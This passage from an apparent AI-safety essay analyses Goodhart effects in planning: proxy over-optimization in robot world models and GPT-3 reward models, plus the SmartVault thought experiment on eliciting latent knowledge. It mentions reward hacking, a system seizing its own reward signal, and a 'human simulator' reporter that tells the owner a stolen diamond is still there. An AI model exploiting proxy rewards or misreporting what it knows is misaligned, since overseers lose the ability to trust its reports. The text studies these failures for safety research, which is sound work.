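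An owner who doubts a forecast can ask for a second one. In Yudkowsky's example, a second forecast with an independent, unbiased error would average −$17 and expose the mistake.

It is hard to get a second predictor whose errors are independent of the first one's. In the worked case with 10,000 plans, the second predictor's forecast for the chosen plan depends on how it handles plans for which the first one is unreliable. In both rows for a second predictor, only its errors on ordinary plans are assumed to be independent of the first one's.

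| Source of the figure | Average for the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| First predictor | 5.2 |
| Second predictor, which repeats the first one's errors on outside plans | 4.8 |
| Second predictor, with new random errors on outside plans but the same ignorance | 1.6 |
| Actual result | −3.7 |

Two predictors trained on the same data could easily match the second row, where the new forecast mostly agrees with the old one. The third row is more favourable because the new predictor's errors had no influence on the choice, which removes the selected noise. But neither predictor accounts for these plans being worth −10, so the new forecast is still more than 5 points too high.

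Disagreement between the two forecasts is more informative than agreement. For an ordinary winner, the second forecast is about 0.9 below the first on average and seldom more than 2.5 below. For an outside winner in the third row, it is about 6 below on average. A drop of 6 is a good reason to hold the plan back, whether the cause is ignorance or a very large random error. A drop of 0.5 is only weak reassurance, because two predictors that miss the same problem would also produce it.

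Real outcomes that the planner didn't use when choosing are better than a second model. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the optimizer only the training outcomes, then estimates the chosen policy's value by applying inverse probability weighting to a separate test set, which avoids the curse in the evaluation. But a correct evaluation doesn't make an ineffective policy effective, as the paper notes about earlier corrections for optimistic bias. The estimate is also very uncertain when few test cases match the new policy, as in the refugee simulation.

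### More data of the ordinary kind

If collecting more data shrinks the overestimate, noise was probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, the predictor may be the wrong kind of model, or the new data may still not cover the plans that the search selects. Bastani and colleagues give an extreme case, in which they fitted a straight line to unlimited, noiseless data.

Better accuracy on ordinary plans can make the result worse. Suppose more data halves the standard deviation of the errors on ordinary plans in the worked case, from 0.5 to 0.25, and changes nothing else. The true value of the chosen plan rises from 2.0 to 2.2 when there are 100 plans, but falls from −3.7 to −4.5 when there are 10,000. With 10,000 plans, the extra data makes the highest-rated ordinary plan less overrated, so its rating drops from about 4.3 to 4.0 and the chance that a bad plan beats it rises from 53% to 60%.

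Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much search a given amount of data can support. They consider a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. The answers' true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction f of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. If K limits the KL divergence from the original model, the average gain in true reward is at most

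σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2fM)}).

The data term comes from the same argument as the earlier limit on the largest of N errors. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. The model can therefore do no better than find the best relevant answer among those 2M.

Beyond the point where K equals the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit. The useful K grows slowly with data: a hundredfold increase in data raises it by at most about 4.6, roughly the increase needed to choose from a hundred times as many samples. Two assumptions affect how this result applies to a vault. The model treats rewards as independent, so data about one answer doesn't help predict the rewards of similar ones, but real predictors generalize better. On the other hand, answers missing from the data are only average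 in this model, whereas the vault's unfamiliar plans are disastrous.

Data about the chosen plans is a different matter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* works out what should happen if engineers divide the optimization into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one. If each round covers a distance of d/k and has the same α and β, the total true quality is

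k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The gain, βd ln k, comes entirely from the β term, which the paper mostly attributes to extremal Goodhart. So if retraining on optimized outputs helps much more than retraining on the same amount of ordinary data, unfamiliar outputs are the likelier cause. The paper assumes for simplicity that α and β are constant, and expects the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

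### Checks that don't require carrying out a plan

The planner can look at the distribution of ratings before acting. If the vault rates 100,000 random plans in the worked case, the ordinary ones should produce a rating above 5.5 in only about one of every 23 such searches, but the actual list would contain about three ratings that high. An owner who noticed this would know that something other than the usual variation was at work, but not whether those plans were outstanding or their ratings were badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues faced the same limit when they measured the tails of two reward models without knowing the true values.

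The winner's rating is informative for the same reason. In the worked case, a plan rated 4.8 is as likely to be outside as inside, and a plan rated 7.5 has about one chance in 100,000 of being inside. But calculating these odds requires knowing what the bad plans are like, and an owner who knew that would exclude them.

Jia and colleagues also rate a plan that is already known to work. If it rates higher than anything the search found, the problem is in the search, which missed a higher-rated plan. If the search's own plans rate higher and then fail, the ratings are wrong. This check can keep an owner from strengthening a search that is already too strong. It doesn't distinguish noise from unfamiliarity, since either can make a bad plan rate higher than a good one.

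### A real trial

The most direct check is to carry out the plan. In the worked case with 10,000 plans, an ordinary winner falls short by about 0.9 on average and rarely by more than 2, while an outside winner falls short by about 16, so one trial is enough to tell them apart, provided the owner can tolerate the result.

One good result is weak evidence that the next search will go well. With 1,000 plans, the vault's search chooses an ordinary plan 89% of the time, so ten separate searches have about a 32% chance of producing ten ordinary plans in a row. After such a run, the owner might trust the predictor and allow a search over 10,000 plans.

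Success can also be wrongly credited to the final choice of plan. Zhang and Li found that after a wide search, the top-rated candidate succeeded about as often as one drawn at random from the final candidates, because the search had already reached an area full of working plans. They recommend also executing other candidates to measure how well the ratings separate good ones from bad ones.

Trials at several rating levels would help to identify which effect dominates. With normal, independent noise, average true value should keep rising with rating, at a slope below 1. In the worked case, it instead rises until a rating of about 3.5, where plans are worth 2.5 on average, and falls below zero by 4.5. Heavy-tailed noise can also produce a turning point, but repeated estimates with independent errors would remove that noise, though not a bias that all the predictors share.

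In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, David Manheim recommends that a system not move too quickly towards higher ratings without an external check, especially where it has no data. He regards regressional error as unavoidable whenever a system optimizes a fixed, imperfect measure, and extremal error as an avoidable mistake of over-optimizing. He expects similar precautions to help with both, such as limiting the optimization or letting people revise the measure. Those two precautions plausibly do, but not every correction helps with both. In the worked case, shrinking all ratings by the same fraction would correct the forecasts for ordinary plans, but the planner would still choose the same disastrous ones.

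### Criticisms of the taxonomy

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an example of Goodhart's law. People usually take the law to mean that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a coach picks basketball players by height, and average ability rises with height across the whole range. The tallest candidate probably won't be the best player, but height still predicts ability as well as it did before the coach selected on it. On this view, the name should apply only to failures beyond the unavoidable loss from an imperfect correlation.

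This is a fair description of normal noise. It works less well for heavy-tailed noise, where an option with a very high rating can be worth less than one with a moderate rating. Selection then does make the measure useless, even though the only error is independent. If the regressional category were dropped, this failure would fit no category unless extremal Goodhart were defined by the shape of the relationship between rating and value.

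The post also argues that most of the categories describe statistical relationships, while adversarial Goodhart describes agents and their goals, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. The author has mostly accepted this as the best anyone can do. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant already acknowledge or address some of these points in their paper, and that a later series of his posts might clarify the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart.

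The categories overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the effects often occur together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggests that causal Goodhart can be seen as a generalization of regressional Goodhart, and predicts that the two will look alike in its experiments. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure how to classify a system that seizes control of its own reward signal. Its plan is an extreme outlier, which suggests extremal Goodhart, but it also breaks the causal link between the reward and what people wanted. They consider that it might be a fifth type.

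Later writers also use the names differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* calls a measure regressional if its correlation with the goal holds in training but weakens under optimization, which is close to what Garrabrant meant by extremal. Two papers that use the same name may therefore have found different effects, so it helps to compare their definitions first.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concedes that the equation U = V + X may be unnatural because it treats the error as a separate quantity, when each plan has only a rating and a value and the error is the difference between them, but it still considers the framing fairly natural. The two-term split works either way, because it only needs the difference to have an average. The choice of where to draw the region of competence matters more. An owner who knew every error in advance could draw it around the accurate forecasts and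 call all other failures extremal, which would explain nothing. The boundary is useful only if it is based on what the tests covered and not on how the plan turned out.

### An alternative typology

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, proposes to classify these failures by the mistake behind them. The post, which credits the ideas to a colleague named Justin at Convergence Analysis, starts from a causal diagram with arrows from an intervention to a target and from the target to a measurement. A planner can be wrong about

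- structure, meaning which things influence which;
- function, meaning how strongly and in what way they do so;
- randomness, meaning how the unpredictable influences are distributed.

Each mistake can arise because the planner learned the wrong thing, because the world has changed since, or because the planner's own action disturbed a relation that would otherwise have held.

Extremal Goodhart becomes a special case of an error about function, and causal Goodhart becomes an error about structure. In adversarial Goodhart, the environment changes between learning and acting. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the intervention affects the measurement both directly and through the target. This description fits plan selection quite well, since choosing a plan determines both its error and its true value.

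The scheme handles some of the hard cases better than Garrabrant's categories, which don't separate failures that need different remedies. A planner that assumes normal errors when they are heavy-tailed has made a mistake about randomness, so the scheme can separate it from a planner whose errors really are normal. The scheme can also separate two kinds of wrong predictor. One fitted a straight line to a curved relation and was wrong from the start, while the other learned the right relation, which changed when someone replaced the vault's motor.

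It is less helpful before the cause is known. Someone who sees only a rating of 5.2 and a result of −10 can't tell whether the mistake was about structure, function or randomness. The post also attributes all Goodhart problems to misunderstood causal relationships, and it counts a failure only if the planner would, in hindsight, have intervened differently. Yet a planner can know the distribution of its errors exactly, shrink every rating correctly, and still not choose the best plan, because it can't tell which ratings are too high and which are too low. That is hardly a misunderstanding, since no better reasoning from the same ratings would have helped.

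## Experiments on learned predictors under search

In a simulator, researchers can carry out any plan, however bad, and compare the forecast with the result. Jia and colleagues did this with robot planners to find out why they fail. A planner may fail because its search never includes a plan that works, or because it gives its highest rating to a plan that doesn't. More search can fix the first problem but may make the second worse.

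### Missed plans and misrated plans

The tests covered Push-T, Wall, the Metaworld robot arm and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen where an arm reaches for a bottle and picks it up. Three world models, DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and V-JEPA-2-AC, predicted the outcome of each plan. The versions used in the kitchen had learned from recordings of real robots, so the simulated kitchen was new to them. Every planner searched with the cross-entropy method and rated plans by their predicted distance to the goal.

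For most tasks, the researchers took a short segment of a recorded demonstration and used its last frame as the goal, so the recorded actions were a plan known to work. For Wall, they wrote such a plan themselves. After each failure, they used the predictor to score the known plan. If it scored higher than every plan recorded from the search, they classified the failure as a search failure, and otherwise as a scoring failure.

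| Environment and model | Tasks | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 96 | 29 | 5 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 96 | 23 | 5 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 64 | 19 | 6 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 112 | 0 | 67 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 112 | 0 | 85 |
| RoboCasa, DINO-WM | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| RoboCasa, V-JEPA-2-AC | 90 | 0 | 10 |

On Push-T and Wall, most of the planner's failures are search failures, which Jia and colleagues call the search regime. On Metaworld and RoboCasa, most are scoring failures, which they call the scoring regime. RoboCasa is the weakest of the four tests, because an arm that stood still would have passed 69 of its 90 tasks.

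On 64 other Push-T tasks, the researchers executed 900 of the 9,000 plans that each search had rated. The top-rated plan worked on 44 tasks, and on 47 tasks at least one of the 900 plans worked. Even a perfect predictor choosing among those plans would have succeeded on only three of the 20 tasks where the top-rated plan failed.

On Metaworld, the planner's top-rated plan failed on 68 tasks with DINO-WM. In all 68, the plan ended farther from the goal than predicted, typically 2.3 times as far. In one door-opening task, the model predicted that the chosen plan would end at a distance of 0.79, but it ended at 1.67 with the door half open. The model predicted a distance of 1.00 for the known plan, which opens the door and has a true distance of zero.

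### Familiar and unfamiliar plans

The Metaworld records include plans that were not selected by rating, so they can show how selection changes the error. With value measured as negative distance, the median errors for DINO-WM were as follows.

| Plan | Median error X |
|---|---|
| Known solution | −0.58 |
| Demonstration that best matches the task's start and goal | −0.23 |
| Top-rated of 100 demonstrations | −0.14 |
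| Top-rated plan from the planner's own search | +0.29 |

The predictor underrated the plans in the first two rows. The known solution ends exactly at the goal, so any forecast error can only move the predicted outcome away from the goal and make the plan look worse. A rating based on distance from the goal can still easily overrate a bad plan.

Because the best plan's estimate is biased, the optimizer's curse proof doesn't guarantee an overestimate here, but the search typically overrated its choice anyway.

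Selecting among demonstrations raised the median error by only 0.09. Switching to the planner's own search raised it by another 0.43, but that increase could come from comparing many more plans, from building plans unlike the demonstrations, or from both. In the kitchen, forecast errors tended to grow with the distance between a plan's actions and the nearest demonstration, with a rank correlation of 0.39 for DINO-WM. This is evidence that extremal Goodhart contributes to the error, but it doesn't show how much it contributes on Metaworld.

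Errors shared by all plans for a task made up about half of the squared error among the Metaworld demonstrations and 64% among the plans the researchers executed in the kitchen. These shared errors can't explain a bad choice of plan.

### A limit on the loss

Jia and colleagues explain the two regimes with a limit on how much a planner loses by trusting its ratings. With k for the chosen plan and m for the best one, as before, U(k) is at least U(m), so

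V(m) − V(k) ≤ X(k) − X(m).

The loss is therefore at most the difference between the largest and the smallest error on the list. If the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest of N errors averages at most σ√(2 ln N), by the same argument as for the optimizer's curse. The smallest averages at least the negative of that. Together these give

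average loss ≤ 2σ√(2 ln N).

For 9,000 plans the limit is about 8.5σ, and quadrupling the number of plans raises it only to about 9.2σ. The limit is usually far above the real loss. In the earlier case of 100 plans, where true values and errors both had a standard deviation of 1, the planner lost about 0.7, while the limit was 6.1.

The formula still suggests why the regimes differ. If σ is small compared with the gap between good and bad plans, the planner will choose a good plan whenever it has tried one, so its failures must come from the search. If σ is large, the planner can easily choose a bad plan over a good one. For a search over 9,000 failing plans, the theory predicts a search failure with at least 95% probability once the known plan beats them all by about 10σ.

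Real planners break these assumptions. The cross-entropy method adapts its candidates to the errors, and the errors depend on the actions and don't average to zero, so the limit gives no guarantee for a real planner. Even without these assumptions, in every scoring failure the errors of the winning plan and the known plan must differ by at least as much as their true values do.

### Adding candidates

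If errors are large, a bigger search should improve the ratings without improving the results. Jia and colleagues tested this by drawing 1,200 plans per round instead of 300. The distances below are medians for the top-rated plan, and arrows point from the smaller search to the larger one.

| Environment and model | Tasks solved | Predicted distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 62 → 70 | 0.067 → 0.059 | 0.170 → 0.126 |
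| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 68 → 70 | 0.081 → 0.072 | 0.112 → 0.109 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 45 → 43 | 0.317 → 0.308 | 0.628 → 0.667 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 27 → 34 | 0.345 → 0.335 | 0.664 → 0.664 |

The forecasts on Push-T were also too optimistic, but the larger search still improved the outcome there. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted distance in 108 of 112 tasks with each model, but it lowered the actual distance in only 48 tasks with one model and 53 with the other.

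Before measuring actual distances for the larger search, the researchers predicted that the rank correlation across tasks between changes in predicted and actual distance would be above 0.2 on Push-T and below 0.2 on Metaworld. The two models' correlations were 0.51 and 0.24 on Push-T, and −0.10 and −0.02 on Metaworld. The difference between the environments is statistically clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM, which even solved seven more Metaworld tasks with the larger search.

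Searching less didn't help on Metaworld either. On 28 tasks kept for development, DINO-WM solved 13 with 300 plans per round, 9 with 60 and 9 with 30. Every failure was still a scoring failure, so even a search with 450 ratings could find a bad plan that the model rated above the known good one. Over this range, extra search first helped and then stopped helping, but it didn't cause the collapse that can come from heavy-tailed errors or disastrous unfamiliar plans.

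Enlarging a cross-entropy search also changes where its plans come from. To vary only N, the researchers had the model choose from random subsets of plans they had already executed. The Push-T plans came from earlier searches, and the others were demonstrations retrieved without using the predictor.

| Set of plans | Number offered | Solved by the model's choice | Solved by choosing on actual distance | At least one plan works |
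|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1 | 35% | – | 35% |
| | 5 | 65% | – | 67% |
| | 900 | 69% | – | 73% |
| Metaworld | 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| | 5 | 54% | 68% | 77% |
| | 30 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| RoboCasa | 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| | 5 | 53% | 73% | 80% |
| | 30 | 52% | 80% | 88% |

All of these figures are for DINO-WM. On Metaworld, a set of 30 demonstrations nearly always included one that worked, and the distance measure could usually identify it when applied to the real outcomes. When the planner used predicted outcomes instead, it did little better than choosing at random.

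This is the study's best evidence for large errors on fairly ordinary plans, because every candidate came from expert behaviour. The actions could still be unfamiliar when combined with the new starting position, so it isn't a pure test of regressional error. It also doesn't show that extra candidates did harm, since the fall from 54% to 50% is small and even the gain between one candidate and 30 is within the range of chance.

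On Metaworld, averaging the demonstrations without using the predictor worked better than following the predictor's choice. Of 168 new tasks, the predictor's choice among 30 demonstrations solved 84, whereas the average of all 30 solved 127. The retrieval of demonstrations used the hand's target position, and without that information the average solved only 13. Averaging also did badly where the path had to be precise. On Wall it solved 3 of 64 tasks, because the demonstrations passed through the door at different times.

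### Changing only the predictor

Push-T and Metaworld differ in many ways besides the size of their forecast errors, so Jia and colleagues kept the Push-T tasks and search method fixed and damaged the predictor by rounding its weights to fewer bits. The table gives DINO-WM's results on 32 tasks.

| Precision | Tasks solved | Share of failures due to scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 | 22% |
| 6 bits | 17 | 80% |
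| 5 bits | 11 | 90% |
| 4 bits | 0 | 91% |
| 3 bits | 0 | 100% |

JEPA-WM tolerated coarser rounding. Only at 4 bits were most of its failures scoring failures, and it still solved 21 tasks at that precision. The experiment shows that a worse predictor can move the same planner from one regime to the other. But rounding makes forecasts worse for both familiar and unfamiliar plans, so the result is consistent with regressional error, extremal error or a mixture.

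Moving the goal farther away had a similar effect on DINO-WM. With goals 60 steps away instead of 30, scoring caused 13 of its 25 failures, up from 3 of 20. With JEPA-WM, the search still caused 18 of 19 failures. All these experiments ran in simulation, and the evidence for the search regime comes from two simple two-dimensional tasks.

### A stronger optimizer with no extra optimism

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* seems to support the opposite conclusion. A small simulated robot, controlled by forward force and turning, drives around a plane and collects reward for reaching goals. The episode ends if it touches a hazard. World models learned the robot's behaviour from about 0.9 million recorded steps on an easier task and 1.15 million on a harder one.

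The study compares two sampling planners with a local optimizer. One sampler uses the cross-entropy method, and the other, MPPI, gives more weight to better plans when it draws new ones. The local optimizer replaces the learned model with a linear approximation near the current plan, solves that simpler problem exactly, and repeats. Its best version starts from a plan found by a small MPPI search and accepts only changes that improve the score. The samplers ran with 512 plans per round, and again with 65,536 to match the local optimizer's computing time.

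If the local optimizer were better at exploiting the model's mistakes, its forecasts should have been the largest overestimates. The planners' average overestimates ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans and from 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. At 30 steps, the optimizer that started from a sampled plan was within 0.05 of the samplers, and none of those differences was statistically clear.

More sampling also mostly improved the reward. On the easier task, sampling 128 times as many plans raised MPPI's average reward from 0.87 to 1.15, although the cross-entropy method's fell from 0.98 to 0.94. On the harder task, both samplers gained more than 0.1.

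### Why the two studies may differ

Much of the overestimate in the driving study probably did not come from search. A plan covers 10 to 30 steps of an episode that can last 1,000, so a second network has to estimate the reward after the plan ends. The author biased this network's estimates upward by giving errors a weight of 0.7 when the estimate was too low and 0.3 when it was too high. For a normal distribution, this puts the estimate about a third of a standard deviation above the mean. The author expects such training to produce optimistic estimates whichever planner uses the network.

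Any overestimate shared equally by all plans is neither regressional nor extremal error, because it would exist without selection. Its size is unclear because the comparison covers only plans that some planner chose. Executing a few plans picked without regard to their ratings would have measured it.

The errors that did differ between plans may have been too small for this comparison to detect. Six rounds of 512 plans make 3,072 ratings, and six rounds of 65,536 make 393,216. If the plans were independent and equally good, and their errors were normal with standard deviation σ, the larger search would add only about 1.1σ to the overestimate. With σ = 0.1, that is 0.11, which is less than the 0.14 difference between the planners' averages. Jia and colleagues also found no dramatic change when they enlarged an already large search. On Metaworld, the predicted distance fell by only about 3%.

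The planners also differed in how often they replanned. Jia and colleagues carried out each plan in full without taking new observations. The driving robot performed only the first action before replanning, which gave it many chances to abandon a plan whose later steps relied on an error. Its search was also easier, because a ten-step plan consists of just 20 numbers, and the author notes that two-dimensional actions favour the samplers.

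The measure of optimism also misses most of the failures. It uses only steps with at least 299 steps left in the episode. With a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, about two thirds of the collisions happened in the first 300 steps, so those episodes contributed little or nothing to it.

The world model also predicted how close the robot would come to a hazard, and these predictions partly fill this gap. For each planner, between 93% and 98% of collisions followed a plan that the model had marked as unsafe, so false predictions of safety caused few of them. In 720 episodes, the small samplers had 5 and 6 collisions without a warning, the large ones had 7 and 13, and the local optimizer that started from a sampled plan had 12. The higher counts for the large samplers and the optimizer might be due to exploitation or to chance, and the paper found no clear difference between its optimizer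 and any of the samplers.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Errors may have been much smaller for the driving robot than on Metaworld, where they were large enough to ruin the choice, and neither study found that results collapsed as search increased. The driving study is good evidence that a stronger optimizer doesn't always find more errors to exploit, but weak evidence about what would happen with more complicated actions, or if the robot had to commit to a whole plan.

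### Search against a reward model

Experiments with language models have measured a rise and fall in much finer detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* took its measurements on old and fairly small models from the GPT-3 series, but its design is still useful.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. It treated this model's score, the gold reward, as the true value V. The researchers had the model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, kept 10% of the comparisons for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxy's score is the predicted value U.

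The gold model always labeled the answer with the higher gold reward as better, so the labels contained no random noise. Any error in the proxy came from what it failed to learn from its training comparisons.

The researchers optimized against each proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

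With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n it followed the formula

gold reward = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and zero is the original model's average. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

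With invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the formula gives these values.

| Answers compared n | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The quality of the chosen answer peaks when there are about 148 answers to choose from. It is only slightly lower with 1,000 answers than with 100, and even with 60,000 the chosen answer is much better than a random one.

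The earlier formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d), peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. Reinforcement learning moved much farther from the original model for the same improvement, so an equal KL divergence doesn't mean an equally strong search. The curves looked more alike when the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

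Larger proxies were harder to over-optimize, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model didn't make over-optimization worse. For the models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model gained less because its answers were better to begin with.

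### Could heavy-tailed noise explain the fall?

The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart but does not rule out independent noise. One way to check is to look at how the proxy scores grow. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, the proxy scores must be heavy-tailed too, and the highest score then climbs quickly as n increases.

If true values are standard normal, increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 would raise the best rating by about 32% with normal errors and by more with exponential errors. Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom would nearly quadruple it, from about 14 to about 55. The distance d grows by 30% over the same range, and the paper reports that proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d. This growth is close to what normal errors would produce and far below what the Student-t errors would produce.

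So independent errors with very heavy tails are an unlikely explanation. The check can't exclude tails only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, because the paper found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which grew faster at large distances than its fits predicted. But Kwa and colleagues' direct measurements of two reward models' tails are further evidence against very heavy tails.

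A gold reward clearly below zero in the best-of-n experiment would be stronger evidence, since independent noise can't make the chosen answer worse than a random one. The fitted formula becomes negative beyond twice the peak distance, but a measurement would be needed to show that the gold reward does too. With the invented coefficients, reaching that distance would take about 24 million answers.

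The most likely remaining explanation is that the proxy's errors depend on the kind of answer. This doesn't establish that the answers were unlike those in the training data. In best-of-n, the original model generates every candidate, and it also generated the training answers. The proxy might have overrated a kind of answer that was rare in the training data, or a common kind that it had always overrated. Telling these cases apart would require sorting the answers by how well the training data covered them and comparing the proxy's errors in each group.

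### When the stated reward is wrong

True reward can also fall when there is no learned predictor. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied small decision problems, such as grid worlds, in which they could compute both the true reward and a deliberately imperfect proxy exactly. In about 19% of their experiments, the true reward eventually fell as they optimized the proxy harder. This figure depends on the mix of problems and rewards they chose, so it isn't an estimate for practical systems.

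Their geometric explanation treats a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, as a point in space whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates. The proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in a particular direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, because no policy can visit every good situation all the time.

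In an invented two-dimensional example, the proxy reward is x and the true reward is 0.8x + 0.6y, so their directions are about 37° apart. The possible policies satisfy 2x + y ≤ 2 and y ≥ −1. An optimizer that follows the proxy starts at (0, 0) and moves along the x axis, and both rewards rise until it reaches the boundary at (1, 0). It can then increase x only by moving along the boundary towards (1.5, −1). When it gets there, the proxy has risen from 1 to 1.5, but the true reward has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6.

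This resembles the earlier example of a correlation inside a disc. The proxy is wrong in the same way everywhere, and the limits on what is possible determine when that begins to matter. The result is therefore evidence for one form of extremal Goodhart, but we can't learn anything about forecast errors from it, because these problems have none.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Suppose the true reward's direction is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the optimizer is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it is moving at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true one. As long as that sum is below 90°, the true reward must be rising. The rule is to stop once φ exceeds 90° − θ. In the example, the slide along the boundary is at about 63° to the proxy's direction, which exceeds the limit of 53°, so the optimizer stops at (1, 0), just before the true reward would fall.

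The guarantee covers every possible true reward within the angle θ, so the optimizer will often stop while the actual reward is still rising. If the true reward in the example were x + 0.2y, sliding to the corner would raise it from 1 to 1.3, but an optimizer given only the 37° limit would still stop at (1, 0). The rule also requires a reliable estimate of θ, which has to come from information about the true reward. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the optimizer may keep going after the true reward has started to fall.

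## What an honest report of the predictor's beliefs leaves unsolved

In a simulator, researchers can look up what a plan really did. The SmartVault's owner has only a camera, which a plan can fool, so Christiano and colleagues want her to be able to question the predictor. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge means facts that the predictor uses to make its forecasts but that don't appear in the forecast footage.

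### The failure an honest reporter removes

Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. If the screen goes up between two frames, the footage looks exactly like that of a night with no theft. This example comes from *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's post about a contest for ways to train an honest reporter.

The simplest way to get an honest reporter would be to train it on cases that people fully understand and hope that it stays honest in the others. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would answer the training cases correctly. A direct translator converts the predictor's beliefs into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If the diamond is gone but a screen hides this from the camera, the direct translator tells the owner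 that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but the post describes how each main family of proposals could produce a dishonest reporter.

Suppose someone solves this and the vault gets a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues count the problem as solved only if the reporter never gives an answer that the system clearly knows to be worse than another. Roughly, the system knows a fact if some feature of its computation tracks that fact and the tracking helps make its forecasts accurate. Such a reporter would reveal the screen, but they acknowledge that it would not reveal a trick the predictor itself had missed. They also set aside Goodhart effects, among other topics, though they expect some of these topics to come up on the way to a solution.

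In the earlier division of the error X, an honest reporter can remove the part of R − V that comes from judging by appearances, but it leaves U − R, which comes from wrong forecasts.

### A plan that burns the diamond

Suppose robbers are on their way, and the best familiar plan has a 97% chance of keeping the diamond safe. The search finds another plan, which fills the vault with air at 900 °C until the robbers give up. The predictor learned about heat from recordings of jewellers' furnaces, where rubies and sapphires came out unharmed. Its training data included no heated diamonds, and it predicts a 99.9% chance that this one will survive. But diamond is carbon, and in air that hot it slowly burns to carbon dioxide.

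The owner asks whether anyone will tamper with the camera and whether the robbers will get in, and the reporter correctly answers no to both. She then asks whether the diamond will be on the pedestal in the morning. The reporter answers yes, which is an honest statement of what the predictor believes. Further questions about the outcome don't help, because nothing in the predictor's computation represents the burning.

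An owner who remembered her school chemistry would veto this plan. But the vault is useful because it can carry out plans that nobody can follow, and such a plan could contain the same kind of mistake in a step that nobody understands.

The argument behind the example has four premises:

1. The reporter states the predictor's beliefs faithfully.
2. The planner chooses the plan whose reported consequences look best.
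3. The predictor is sincerely mistaken about some of the plans within reach.
4. The search favours plans whose mistakes make them look better.

The first two premises imply that if the predictor knows a plan is harmful, the plan gets a bad report and loses to any plan with a good one. So when a harmful plan wins, the predictor almost certainly doesn't know about the harm, and questioning it won't reveal the harm. The other two premises are needed to show that harmful plans will win often. How often depends on how many plans the predictor misjudges are within the search's reach.

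In an invented example, one plan in a hundred tampers with the camera, and the predictor correctly predicts the tampering. One plan in a thousand is like the hot-air plan. Both kinds look perfect in the forecast footage and score higher than every ordinary plan.

| Plans compared | Harmful choice without a reporter | Harmful choice with an honest reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 67% | 10% |
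| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An honest reporter lets the vault compare about eleven times as many plans at the same risk. This nearly solves the problem for a small search, but it makes almost no difference for a search over 10,000 plans, because after the reporter rules out the tampering plans, about ten other plans remain that the predictor wrongly expects to work.

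The third premise is hard to dispute for any predictor that learned from limited data, as the failed plans on the simulated robot arm showed. The fourth premise is less secure, because a predictor that predicted bad outcomes for anything unfamiliar would rate the hot-air plan low, and the plan would not be chosen. Still, one general reason to expect favourable mistakes at the top of the list is that a plan rated 99.9% can be overrated by as much as 99.9 percentage points but underrated by only 0.1.

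### A predictor that reports its uncertainty

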